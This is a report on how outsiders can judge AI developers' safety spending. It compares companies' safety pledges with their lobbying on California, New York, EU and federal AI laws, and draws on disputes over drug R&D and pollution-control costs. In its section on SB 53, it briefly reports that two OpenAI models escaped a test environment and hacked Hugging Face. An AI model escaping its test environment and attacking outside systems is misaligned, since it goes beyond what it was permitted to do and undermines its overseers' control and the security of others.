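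Cash is a better guide to what a company can afford. Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. The same two percentages put safety compute at about $0.82 billion over those months, or 12 percent of that cash. Anthropic also raised $65 billion from investors in May. Not all of its cash is free to spend, because it has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Rijo.

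### Months of lead

A lab's competitive loss from a delay is better measured as a share of its lead than in money, because the lab may care more about staying ahead than about a quarter's sales. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. Anthropic's announced six-week delay is between 17 and 35 percent of that lead.

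Those figures describe countries, but a company can also lose ground to rivals at home. If Anthropic's lead over OpenAI were three months, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of it. If Anthropic were behind, the delay would widen the gap. Outsiders can't measure these leads well because each lab has unreleased models. A company also loses less ground if its rival pauses too, because two labs that both stop for six weeks keep the same distance between them.

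A delayed start need not delay the finish by as much. In Gan's model, a lab's compute doubles every six months, so a lab that starts later has more chips. Gan assumes that at full speed AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at virtually all mental work. Under the model's formula for research speed, a complete six-week halt to capability research at the start of that period would delay the end by only about two weeks. Anthropic's actual delay was narrower than a complete halt, so its effect should be smaller still. Outsiders should therefore ask how late the lab expects to reach its next few milestones, as well as how long it waited to begin.

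### What customers give up

Gan's main model measures the cost of safety compute by the services customers lose, where services are an index of how much compute customers get and how good the models are. The index puts the loss in the same units whether the chips used for safety are taken from customers or from capability research.

Gan's imaginary lab starts by using 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for serving customers. A regulator wants more safety research but won't let customers lose more than 11.5 percent of the services they would otherwise receive over the 18 months, or about 2.1 months' worth.

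If the chips come out of customers' share of compute, safety's share can rise to 14.8 percent while customers' share falls to 35.2 percent. Gan assumes that value grows with the square root of compute, so customers lose 22 percent of their compute but only 11.5 percent of its value. This does not delay any capabilities.

If capability research supplies the chips, each percentage point delays the end of the 18 months by about three days. Safety researchers then get more time before each new capability arrives, so each point removes 25 percent more danger than a point taken from customers. But customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will no longer need once the most advanced AI exists.

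Which source of compute removes more danger for each unit of services lost depends on how many of those freed chips can serve customers. If all of them can, every delay loses a lot of services, and taking compute from customers removes about a third more danger per unit lost. If none of them can, perhaps because the lab built them for training, taking compute from research removes about a third more. In the baseline, the better source changes at the point where customers would end up with 63.5 percent of compute.

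The share of compute a lab spends on safety doesn't show what the lab gave up. A lab that takes 5 percent of its compute from customers gives up sales but doesn't slow its capability research, while taking the same 5 percent from capability research does slow it. Gan suspects that Anthropic sells less compute than customers would buy because it values research chips above the revenue they could earn. If so, that revenue understates what Anthropic would give up by moving chips from capability research to safety.

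The result depends on how much of its compute the lab spends on capability research. If that share is above 64 percent, the lab loses less by taking compute from research, whatever happens to the freed chips, because each percentage point removed slows the lab less. Anthropic's figure of 73 percent is above that threshold, and Epoch AI's estimates for other years fall on both sides of it. The 73 percent includes free users and internal use, so Gan accepts that the true research share could be below 64 percent.

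The model's other assumptions are also open to dispute. It uses the AI Futures Project's figure of a 75 percent chance of losing control of AI at full speed, and it treats rivals as a fixed deadline instead of modelling what they would do. Research can become the cheaper source in every case if customers' extra compute loses value faster than the square root implies, and customers can become the cheaper source if it loses value more slowly. Because the index doesn't measure money, the model can't show how much a company's profits would fall.

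### How much spending the risk would justify

None of these ratios shows whether the spending is enough. Judging that requires comparing the spending with the harm it might prevent. The economist Charles Jones attempted this for the whole US economy in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025).

Jones starts with the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people accept or pay for small changes in their risk of dying. US estimates are around $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. If the danger comes once in the next 20 years, spreading that sum over those years gives roughly 5 percent of GDP a year. Jones also points to Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in lost activity to deal with a mortality risk of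 roughly 0.3 percent.

He then models how people would divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk. In the model, some of the danger may be impossible to remove, and each extra dollar removes less than the one before. For most combinations of assumptions he tried, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year was justified, even without counting the welfare of future generations. For the United States, that is roughly $300 billion a year. Anthropic's estimated spending on safety compute is $0.78 billion a year, or about a quarter of a percent of that amount.

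The comparison suggests that revenue is the wrong measure for judging whether society spends enough, because most of the people at risk are neither customers nor owners. It does not show that Anthropic should spend 400 times as much. Jones's figure is for a whole country, including what governments and universities might spend, and a single company could not usefully spend $300 billion on safety research next year.

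A developer could also misuse this kind of reasoning to defend a small budget. If the lives of about 340 million Americans are valued at $10 million each, then spending $0.78 billion a year is justified by lowering the chance of everyone's death by just one in four million. Almost any safety work that achieves anything would pass that test. Passing it shows that the money was worth spending, but the budget is large enough only when spending another dollar would no longer reduce the risk enough to be worthwhile.

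The weakest assumption in both models is how much safety research reduces the risk. Gan points out that nobody has measured this, and sets it to match the AI Futures Project's judgement about what a safer approach could achieve. On that basis, raising safety's share of compute from 5 to 14.8 percent cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent, and spending more of the same budget early cuts it to 51 percent. If safety research were only a tenth as productive, the same compute would reduce the risk much less. Jones's conclusion also depends on how effective the spending is, and if no amount of spending could reduce the risk, the right amount would be zero.

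## Comparing safety pledges with what companies tell lawmakers

Outsiders can also check a developer's claims about safety costs by comparing what it tells the public when it wants credit with what it tells lawmakers when it wants a bill changed. If a company says it already tests its models at great expense, and then says a law requiring the same tests would be ruinous, the two statements are hard to reconcile. The company would pay for the tests with or without the law, so the law should add little cost.

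### How to make the comparison

A pledge and a statement to lawmakers are comparable only if they come from the same company and cover the same activity and period. A company can quietly redefine the activity, as OpenAI did when it told senators that its compute pledge had always covered safety work in general. The period matters because a company may change its mind for good reasons.

The next step is to list the law's duties and cross out those the company says it already performs. What remains can cost money in four ways:

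> Law's incremental cost = new safety work + paperwork + expected liability + lost flexibility

Lost flexibility is the value a company loses when it is no longer free to change or drop a practice. In an invented example, a lab says it spends $50 million a year on testing and tells lawmakers that a testing law would cost it $60 million a year. The lab already runs all the required tests, so the law adds no safety work. The paperwork takes 2,000 hours at $200 an hour, or $0.4 million. The lab estimates a one in a thousand chance each year of a $1 billion court judgment, which adds $1 million, and a 10 percent chance of a launch delay costing $100 million, which adds $10 million. These costs total $11.4 million. The remaining $48.6 million is unexplained and suspiciously close to the existing testing budget.

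The lab may have counted its current testing as a cost of the law. Or it may spend much less on testing than it says, in which case the law really would be expensive. The figures contradict each other, so at least one must be inaccurate, but only the lab's budget could show which.

The last step is to separate the company's own costs from those it predicts for smaller firms. A large lab can truthfully say that a rule would be easy for it but hard for a start-up, if the rule applies to start-ups.

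### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in California in 2024, would have required developers to write and follow a safety protocol and hire auditors for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener that the bill would "slow the pace of innovation" and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. In the same letter, it said that federal voluntary commitments had "reinforced our existing practices". OpenAI and six other companies made those commitments at the White House in 2023, and they included testing models before release. Wiener replied that the bill asked large labs to do "what they've already committed to doing" (Payment Expert, 2024).

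OpenAI's best reply is that it objected mainly to a state being the regulator. It argued that states would compete with the federal government for scarce experts, and that national security was a federal matter. That argument doesn't conflict with its claim that it already tests its models. Its forecast of a slowdown is weaker, because it gave no figure and did not trace the slowdown to any provision of the bill. It relied on Representative Zoe Lofgren for the risk that companies would withhold models from California. Her letter, which House Science Committee Democrats published, gave one example, Meta's decision not to release some models in Europe. Meta's dispute there was mainly over privacy law, so the example is weak evidence of the burden of safety tests.

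The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* reports that Meta objected to specific duties in the California bill, including "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and unrealistic obligations on open-source providers. A few weeks earlier, at a summit in Seoul, Meta and 15 other companies had promised to set risk thresholds for their models and to withhold any model they could not keep below them. If no standards existed for testing, it is hard to see how Meta planned to keep that promise. Its best reply is that it would choose the thresholds itself under the pledge, while a state official could sue over them under the bill. Meta also publishes its model weights, so it can't recall a model once others have downloaded it.

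The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies noted in *Floor Alert* (2024) that many of their members had signed the White House commitments, and on the same flyer predicted a "potentially devastating impact" from the bill's compliance costs and liability. They objected to liability for "failing to guarantee" against misuse by third parties, but elsewhere on the flyer they described the bill's standard as reasonable care, which is much less than a guarantee. A trade association's flyer is also weak evidence against any one member, since members may disagree.

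The forecasts for small firms need a separate check. LAist reported that more than 130 start-up founders and the investor Y Combinator warned that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech". Very few start-ups spend $100 million training a model. The Chamber's better argument was that start-ups would lose the chance to build on the newest models. That would happen only if large developers withheld those models, so the forecast depends on those developers' costs.

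Anthropic's statements are consistent. Anthropic (2024) told a committee chair in July that it had applied its Responsible Scaling Policy to two major launches and found it "a reasonable burden" for companies able to train such expensive models. It then objected to other parts of the bill: lawsuits before any harm had occurred, a new state agency, and customer checks that duplicated federal rules. After lawmakers adopted some of its amendments, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill "likely presents a feasible compliance burden". Throughout, it treated the cost of the safety work separately from liability and paperwork.

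Anthropic also made the best case for flexibility. It wrote that its first attempt to apply its policy to a launch had "uncovered many ambiguities", and that a law might lock companies into poor methods. It has since used that flexibility to change the policy. The advocate Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms Mowshowitz reproduces, says version 3 dropped Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control. Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility. Keeping the earlier commitment would have required Anthropic to give up something real, whether or not a law enforced it.

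### SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

After the veto, Senator Scott Wiener wrote a narrower bill, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. His office said the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments" and named Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that had made them. If so, the law should have required little of those four companies beyond what they had already promised.

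The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed Anthropic as a supporter of SB 53, while the Chamber of Commerce and two other trade associations opposed the bill unless it was amended. It also recorded that amendments had cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. So liability under SB 53 itself can't explain a forecast of very large costs for a company with billions in revenue.

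OpenAI did not support the bill before it became law. In August 2025 its head of global affairs, Lehane (2025), asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they signed the European Union's Code of Practice, which he said "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated in California". That is close to saying that the bill would cost OpenAI little beyond paperwork. He warned mostly of the burden on smaller developers, but the final law reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (2026). OpenAI can fairly reply that Lehane wrote before lawmakers had settled the text.

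A year later OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that the company wanted developers to monitor models still in training, after two of its own had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI changed its position after new evidence, so the two statements fail the same-period rule. OpenAI has also not said whether it will do this monitoring without a law, so there is no pledge to compare with the request. If it will, the amendment would change little for OpenAI and would mostly bind its competitors. Fortune (2026) quoted an expert who doubted that safety was OpenAI's only motive.

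OpenAI's safety pledges agree with what it tells lawmakers in a case where the proposed law matches its practice. OpenAI (2026) supported SB 1119, a California bill on children's use of chatbots, because the bill built on protections the company said it had long backed in its products.

The test also applies when a company says that supporting a law cost it a lot. In October 2026, Amodei listed Anthropic's role in passing SB 53 among steps that were "very costly to us commercially". If SB 53 mostly turned existing practice into law, obeying it cost Anthropic little. Amodei says the reason is that supporting regulation was "politically perilous" at the time. That may well be true, but losses from political backlash need different evidence, such as a lost government contract. He would also have to subtract any advantage Anthropic gained when the law bound rivals that had been doing less.

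Lawmakers can contradict themselves in the same way. Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, said it would "not require many changes" from what the vast majority of AI companies were doing. But Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom* presents his argument that companies have broken voluntary commitments and cut safety work to launch faster. The more promises they have broken, the more the law will cost them. Bores could reply that most companies keep their promises and that the law is for the rest. The costs would then fall on the companies that had been doing the least, which also have the most reason to call the law ruinous.

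### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for licences and safety standards for powerful models. Eight days later he told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act, but would stop operating in Europe if it couldn't. Within days he said OpenAI had no plans to leave, and in 2025 the company signed the act's Code of Practice for general-purpose models. Altman's best defence is that the draft was still changing and that he had objected to particular definitions. Still, his threat turned out to be a poor indication of how much complying would cost OpenAI.

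Google signed the code too, but warned that the act and the code risked slowing AI development in Europe. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope" of the act. Five months earlier, Meta had published its own framework for catastrophic risks, and the code's safety chapter also centres on such a framework. But the code has separate chapters on copyright and transparency, so Meta could object to those without contradicting its safety pledge. Meta also still had to comply with the act, so its refusal to sign doesn't show what compliance would cost.

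### The federal bills of 2026

*Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic told Congress not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law. In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it persuaded a federal court and the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

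Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the court would have to consider the harm that a blocking order might do to the developer.

The draft required independent evaluations, but Anthropic already plans to admit outside evaluators, so this would add little to its costs. An order to stop selling a model could cost Anthropic a great deal, and the draft restricted the power to issue one. Anthropic had reason to fear such orders, because it had switched off two models in June in response to one. The draft therefore gives some idea of which costs Anthropic was willing to write into law.

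According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a spokesperson said the bill reflected proposals that Anthropic had been advocating to federal and state lawmakers since June. Anthropic's head of federal affairs later called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Hashim also found parts of the draft better than the FRONTIER Act, including its rules on security and on AI that automates research. Anthropic had not claimed that a strict law would be ruinous. Its draft conflicts with its call for a rigorous law, which is a promise about policy and involves no cost figure.

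Anthropic's two positions on 72-hour reporting deadlines do not conflict under the same-activity rule, because they cover different activities. In 2024 it asked California to give developers 15 days instead of 72 hours to report a safety incident, arguing that the shorter deadline would distract people from dealing with it. Its 2026 draft gives evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent risk, but those evaluators would have finished their assessment, while the developer would still have been handling an emergency.

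OpenAI's position is harder to test. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, supports independent audits, incident reports and strong security standards. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI's federal proposal gave much more detail on how to override state laws than on how to measure risks or who would assess them. Nobody can estimate the cost of an audit until someone defines what the auditor must check.

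### Estimates of what compliance would cost

The letters to lawmakers predict slowdowns and departures but contain almost no cost figures. The available estimates come from elsewhere.

Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked leading language models to read a draft of the RAISE Act and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. He opposed the bill and warned that official projections tend to be too low. In an earlier analysis, also published by the think tank AEI, language models' estimates for risk assessments under California's privacy law were several times the official one.

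| Rule | Method | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, June 2025 draft | Language models | 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, then 280 to 1,600 a year |
| Risk assessments under California's privacy law | Economists working for the state | 120 hours, then 18 to 36 a year |
| The same risk assessments | Language models | 400 to 580 hours |
| EU AI Act, one high-risk system worth €170,000 | European Commission, 2021 | €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification |

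SB 53 is missing from the table because the California Legislature's fiscal analysis covers costs to state agencies, several of them "unknown but potentially significant", but not to developers. The EU figures are for systems such as software that screens job applicants. The Commission produced them before the act had rules for general-purpose models.

Even Rinehart's highest figure is small for a large developer. At a guessed rate of $200 an hour, 2,810 hours would cost $562,000, which is less than Anthropic took in every five minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The figure can also be used to check Lehane's warning that a patchwork of state laws diverts resources that would be better invested in safety. If three states each required 2,810 hours with no overlap, a company would need about four full-time employees to comply, equal to 2 percent of the roughly 200 safety staff that Olson estimated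 OpenAI had. That would be a very heavy burden for a start-up with ten employees, but these laws don't put their main duties on start-ups.

The hours probably leave out most of the liability and lost flexibility, which companies complained about most. They also assume that the developer already does the safety work. A public dispute in Europe was partly about incremental cost, the amount that rules add to what companies already spend. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, estimated in 2021 that the AI Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. The Centre for European Policy Studies, whose research it had used, objected that the highest compliance cost, 17 percent of a system's cost, applied only to companies that did not already meet any of the requirements.

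CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that "mirror industrial practice" became law. This is a reason to expect the laws that passed to cost companies little. Low compliance costs under SB 53 therefore can't show that companies exaggerated the cost of SB 1047, which would have required more.

Companies have also spent far more on influencing laws than Rinehart estimates it would cost to comply with one. OpenAI reported $1.76 million of federal lobbying for 2024, and Anthropic reported $720,000, though both sums cover many subjects besides safety. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president at the time, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, began in 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges and chose Bores as its first target. That is almost 180 times the highest estimate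 of one developer's first-year cost of complying with RAISE. The donors may have feared liability, orders to stop selling a model, or stricter laws to follow, and were probably not worried about paperwork. An honest cost forecast would have included a figure for each of those three risks.

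## What disputes over drug and pollution-control costs teach

For half a century, drug makers have cited research costs to defend their prices to governments, and factory owners have cited the cost of cleaner equipment to oppose environmental rules. Economists have checked some of these claims, and several of the problems they met also arise with AI developers' claims about safety costs.

### How the Tufts estimate reached $2.6 billion

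The best-known figures for the cost of a new drug come from the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development, a university centre partly funded by drug companies. *The price of innovation* (2003) put the average at $802 million, using confidential answers from ten companies about 68 drugs. Half of that, $403 million, was money the companies had spent. *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry* (DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen, 2016) repeated the exercise with 106 drugs and put the average at $2,558 million in 2013 dollars.

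They started with the cost of testing drugs on people, which happens in three phases. Phase I cost $25.3 million per drug on average, phase II $58.6 million and phase III $255.4 million. Only 59.5 percent of drugs reached phase II and 21.1 percent reached phase III, so the average drug that entered trials cost $114.2 million. Regulators could be expected to approve 11.83 percent of the drugs, and the economists charged the cost of the failures to the successes:

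> $114.2 million ÷ 0.1183 = $965 million per approved drug

Companies often can't tie laboratory work done before the trials to a particular drug. The economists therefore took each company's yearly research totals, allowed for a five-year gap between laboratory work and trials, and calculated that 30.8 percent of research spending came before the trials. That implies another $430 million per approved drug.

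The last step was to add the cost of capital. Investors in a new drug wait about ten years for a return and could have earned money elsewhere in the meantime. DiMasi and his co-authors used a rate of 10.5 percent a year, so a dollar spent ten years before approval counted as $2.71.

| Millions of 2013 dollars | Cash spent | Capital charge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before human trials | 430 | 668 | 1,098 |
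| Human trials | 965 | 495 | 1,460 |
| Total | 1,395 | 1,163 | 2,558 |

The capital charge is 45 percent of the total. More than half of it comes from the work before human trials, the stage for which the economists had no costs for individual drugs. The total also depends heavily on the rate. At 3 percent a year, which governments often use for public projects, the same spending adds up to $1,653 million.

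### Why other estimates are lower

In 2001 the consumer group Public Citizen estimated that a new drug cost its maker $110 million in cash after tax, including spending on failed drugs. The industry's trade association stood by a figure of $500 million. KFF Health News' *Pharmaceutical Companies Overstate Drug Research and Development Costs, Public Citizen Study Finds* summarised newspaper coverage that attributed the gap to different definitions of research and development.

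Light and Warburton (2011), in *Demythologizing the high costs of pharmaceutical research*, recalculated the $802 million estimate. They removed the capital charge, which left $403 million. They guessed that tax savings pay for half of research, which left $201 million. They replaced the average with the median, because a few very expensive drugs raise the average, and got $149 million. Finally, they noted that the Tufts figure covered only new chemicals that companies had developed themselves, about a fifth of newly approved products. Spreading the cost over all new products, including variations on existing drugs, gave $43.4 million.

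Each of these steps changes what the estimate measures. The tax step measures what a company pays after tax instead of the resources the research uses, and anyone who takes it should also count the company's sales after tax. The median describes a typical drug, but an industry that must recover its total spending has to recover the average cost per drug. The last step is fair if a company says "per new drug" without saying which drugs it means, and Light and Warburton say the press used the $802 million figure that way.

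The capital charge is the most disputed item. Light and Warburton accept that a company should count it when deciding whether to start a project, but say it is unreasonable as a claim on public money. They argue that drug companies have to do research to stay in business and pay for it from sales of existing drugs. DiMasi and colleagues reply that drug research is a risky investment like any other, and that readers who reject the charge can use the cash figure, which the team also publishes. The charge is a real cost to investors, but it is not money the company spent.

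Critics also question the inputs. Almashat (2017), in *Pharmaceutical Research Costs*, an article for Public Citizen, cites a consulting firm's estimate of $163 million for phase III trials, compared with the Tufts centre's $255 million. Using the lower figure in the same calculation reduces the cash cost from $1,395 million to about $1,160 million. That is a large change, but the capital charge explains much more of the disagreement.

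The main difficulty with the Tufts figures is that outsiders can't check the data. The companies chose whether to take part, and the economists aren't allowed to share their answers. According to Light and Warburton, the centre invited 24 companies to take part in the 2003 study and ten supplied data. The 2016 study compared its sample with 1,442 drugs from the 50 largest companies and found similar types of drug and similar success rates. That is good evidence that the sample was typical of large companies' drugs, but it doesn't verify the costs.

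In *Estimated Research and Development Investment Needed to Bring a New Medicine*, Wouters, McKee and Luyten used drug companies' filings with the US securities regulator instead of confidential data. They found usable figures for only 63 of the 355 drugs approved from 2009 to 2018, because many companies were private or foreign, or reported only their total research spending. The average estimated cost per drug was $1,559 million and the median was $1,142 million, with the same 10.5 percent capital charge.

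In 2018 dollars, the Tufts average is about $2.8 billion. Most of the gap between it and the Wouters average comes from work before human trials, which companies' filings often leave out or don't assign to a drug. When Wouters and his co-authors assumed that this work made up about 43 percent of the cost, as in the Tufts study, their average rose to $2.6 billion. But among the 19 drugs whose filings did show early costs, the median share was under 10 percent and the highest was 40.5 percent. The true share probably lies between that median and 43 percent, since filings miss some early work. Wouters and colleagues attribute the rest of the gap to larger companies' more expensive trials and different assumptions about how often drugs fail.

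*Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* (2025), by Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, used a different method. They compared the total research spending of 264 companies with the number of months patients spent in the companies' trials to get a cost per patient-month, then multiplied it by the patient-months behind each of 38 drugs approved in 2019. The median cost per drug was $150 million in direct spending, $193 million with a capital charge of 8.1 percent a year, and $708 million with the cost of failures also included. The corresponding average was $1.31 billion, but leaving out two drugs cut it to $950 million.

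Their method covers early research because it spreads all of a company's research spending over its trials. However, it dates that early spending to the time of the trials, so the capital charge has fewer years to build up. The charge added 42 percent to their average direct cost, compared with 83 percent to the Tufts cash figure.

| Estimate | Data | Capital charge | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
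| DiMasi and colleagues | Confidential survey | 10.5% | $2,558 million | Not given |
| Wouters and colleagues | Public filings | 10.5% | $1,559 million | $1,142 million |
| Mulcahy and colleagues | Public filings and trial records | 8.1% | $1,310 million | $708 million |
| Light and Warburton | Tufts figures, after tax, all new products | None | $58.7 million | $43.4 million |

The rows use dollars of different years, but inflation explains little of the spread. Who pays for the research may matter more. *OD07 Disaggregation Of The Costs Of Pharmaceutical Research And Development* (Fabian and Wild, 2025) reviewed 24 studies and found that the five highest estimates all came from studies with industry funding or affiliations. This suggests bias but doesn't prove it, because researchers with industry ties also get data from the largest companies, whose trials may cost more.

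### Who may see the records

The US government tried to see drug makers' cost records itself. Merck had sold medicines to federal agencies under fixed-price contracts, which let the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, examine records "directly pertinent" to those contracts. In 1974 the GAO asked for Merck's cost records as part of a study of the drug industry, and Merck went to court.

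In Bowsher v. Merck (1983), the Supreme Court let the auditors see the direct costs of making the medicines, but not records of research, marketing, distribution and administration, unless Merck had assigned those costs to the contracts. The justices reasoned that Congress had wanted to protect public money without giving auditors a general right to look into a supplier's business. Since Merck's research supported all its products, almost none of it belonged to any one contract.

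Public Citizen called this a nine-year legal battle that the industry won, and noted in 2001 that Congress could subpoena the records but had not done so. European lawmakers have also been cautious. *Unmet medical needs definition and incentives* describes a proposal to give some incentives only to drug companies that disclosed their research costs and public funding. In its 2023 reform plan, the European Commission asked companies to report only the public funding they had received directly.

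Sponsors can disclose costs in detail when they want to. *Cost analysis of the TB-PRACTECAL clinical trial on novel tuberculosis treatment regimens* gives the actual costs of a trial item by item, including €2.3 million for medicines, or 7 percent of the total. A single trial is much easier to account for than a company's research programme, but the list shows readers what the researchers counted.

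### What factories reported

The US Census Bureau asked manufacturers directly what they spent on pollution control. Its survey of pollution abatement costs and expenditures ran almost every year from 1973 to 1994, and again for 1999 and 2005. In the 2005 survey, factories reported $20.7 billion in running costs for pollution control, less than 1 percent of their sales, and $5.9 billion in new investment.

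Some of this spending was easy to identify. A chimney filter only catches pollution, so its whole price counts. A new production line that pollutes less and also wastes less material was much harder to classify. Suppose, with invented prices, that a paper mill buys a cleaner and more efficient boiler for $10 million when an ordinary one costs $8 million. The mill could report the extra $2 million as the cost of reducing pollution. But if it would have paid that much more anyway to save fuel, the correct figure is zero. And if nobody sells the ordinary boiler any more, the mill has no price to compare against.

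Jaffe, Peterson and colleagues (1995), in *Environmental Regulation and the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing*, pointed out a further difficulty. The survey asked companies to compare their spending with what they would have spent without regulation. Many would have controlled some pollution anyway, to avoid lawsuits or to stay on good terms with their neighbours, so different companies could reasonably subtract different amounts for this.

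Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih (2001), in *The Cost of Environmental Protection*, tested whether plants' reported spending on pollution control matched its real cost. They linked the survey answers to each plant's output and total costs, and estimated how much total costs rose for each extra dollar of reported spending. A rise of exactly a dollar would mean the reports were accurate. A smaller rise would mean pollution control saved money elsewhere in the plant, and a larger one would mean it caused costs the plant had recorded under other headings. They compared each plant with itself over time because an old or badly run plant might have both high pollution-control spending and high total costs for unrelated reasons.

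Total costs rose by 82 cents for each dollar of reported costs. The standard error was 42 cents, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about $1.64. The result does not support the idea that reported costs greatly understate the burden on average, but it is too imprecise to show that they overstate it.

In *Estimating the Hidden Costs of Environmental Regulation*, Joshi, Krishnan and Lave (2001) got a very different result for steel mills. When the visible cost of regulation rose by $1, total costs rose by $10 to $11, mostly in accounts not labelled as environmental. The two studies used different plants and methods, so both could be right about their own samples. The spending that companies label as environmental can leave out most of the cost in one industry and slightly overstate it in others.

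### Forecasts and what happened afterwards

Governments also forecast what a rule will cost before they adopt it. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, compared such forecasts for 28 rules with later studies of their costs. The forecasts of total cost were too high for 14 rules and too low for three.

For rules by the US environmental and workplace safety agencies, forecasts of the cost per unit, such as the cost of cutting a ton of pollution, were often accurate, and the errors were too high about as often as too low. Forecasts of total cost were too high mainly because the rules achieved less than planned. If a government expects 100 factories to spend $1 million each and only 60 do so, it gets the unit cost right but overestimates the total by $40 million. Some factories may have been cleaner than the government thought, and others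 may have ignored the rule. The lower total is then partly bad news, because the benefits are smaller too.

The 28 rules aren't a random sample, because they include only rules that somebody had later studied. The White House budget office reviewed 47 rules in *Validating Regulatory Analysis* (2005) and also found that agencies tended to overestimate costs, though they overestimated benefits more often. Anyone who quotes these studies to dismiss a cost forecast should also mention the cases where agencies underestimated costs.

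The most famous overestimate is of the cost of the US programme to cut sulphur dioxide, a gas from power plants that causes acid rain. A 1990 law capped total emissions and let plants trade permits from 1995. Early forecasts of the price of a permit to emit one ton ran as high as $1,500, but in early 1996 permits sold for around $70. Carlson, Burtraw and colleagues (2000) found in *Sulfur Dioxide Control by Electric Utilities* that, for plants that cut emissions by burning low-sulphur coal, better technology and cheaper coal had more than halved the cost of removing another ton since 1985. The freedom to use these improvements did more to lower costs than trading did.

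Railways had lowered their freight rates after deregulation, which made low-sulphur coal from Wyoming cheap in the Midwest. Some plants would have switched to it without any law, so part of the reduction in emissions had no incremental cost. The permit price also understated what plants had paid. Several had built expensive scrubbers, machines that remove sulphur dioxide from smoke, because they expected permits to be costly. Fewer plants then needed to buy permits, and the price fell.

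### What AI developers could copy

A developer should publish every step from its records to its headline figure. In 2020, Wouters and his colleagues put the chance that a drug entering phase II would win approval at 35.1 percent. A 2022 correction changed it to 21.0 percent, which raised their estimate of the median cost of developing a drug from $985 million to $1,142 million. Readers could follow the change because the method and inputs were public. If Anthropic found a mistake in how it sorted the jobs behind its 6 percent safety share, outsiders could not work out how much the figure should change.

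Cash and opportunity cost need separate lines. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* reports cash outlay as the first of three measures. The gap between cash and opportunity cost could be even wider for AI than for drugs. For Anthropic's safety compute in the first half of 2026, the earlier estimates were about $0.39 billion in cash and up to $2.6 billion in lost sales. A company that published only the larger figure would be doing what drug companies do when they quote $2.6 billion per drug. Most of the opportunity cost would be lost sales, because most AI projects take months, and a capital charge of 10.5 percent a year adds only about 5 percent over six months.

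Developers should also count failed projects the same way for safety and capability when they calculate safety's share of spending. Suppose a lab spends $40 million on safety projects that it finishes and $60 million on ones that it abandons, along with $300 million on finished capability projects and $600 million on abandoned ones. Safety gets 10 percent of all spending, or about 12 percent of spending on finished projects. If the lab counted its abandoned safety projects but not its abandoned capability projects, it could report 25 percent. A project that tested a model and found no danger should count as finished.

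A forecast should come with a date for comparing it with what happened. When Anthropic moved its pretraining run to January, it could have promised to report by the summer of 2027 on when training began, what the security work had changed, and how late the model was. The report should separate the amount of work from its price, because Harrington and his co-authors found that most of the error in forecasts came from the amount. Forecasts about laws can be checked the same way. Rinehart's forecast of the hours needed to comply with the draft RAISE Act is specific enough to compare with developers' timesheets, after allowing for changes to the text.

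A legal right to see records has to specify which records it covers. The US government buys AI from several developers, and an auditor might hope to examine their safety spending through those contracts. After Bowsher v. Merck, a clause covering records "directly pertinent" to a fixed-price contract would probably not be enough, because safety research serves all of a developer's models, as Merck's research served all its drugs. A clause that listed safety budgets, job logs and the history of workload labels would give access to them even if the company had not assigned the costs to the contract.

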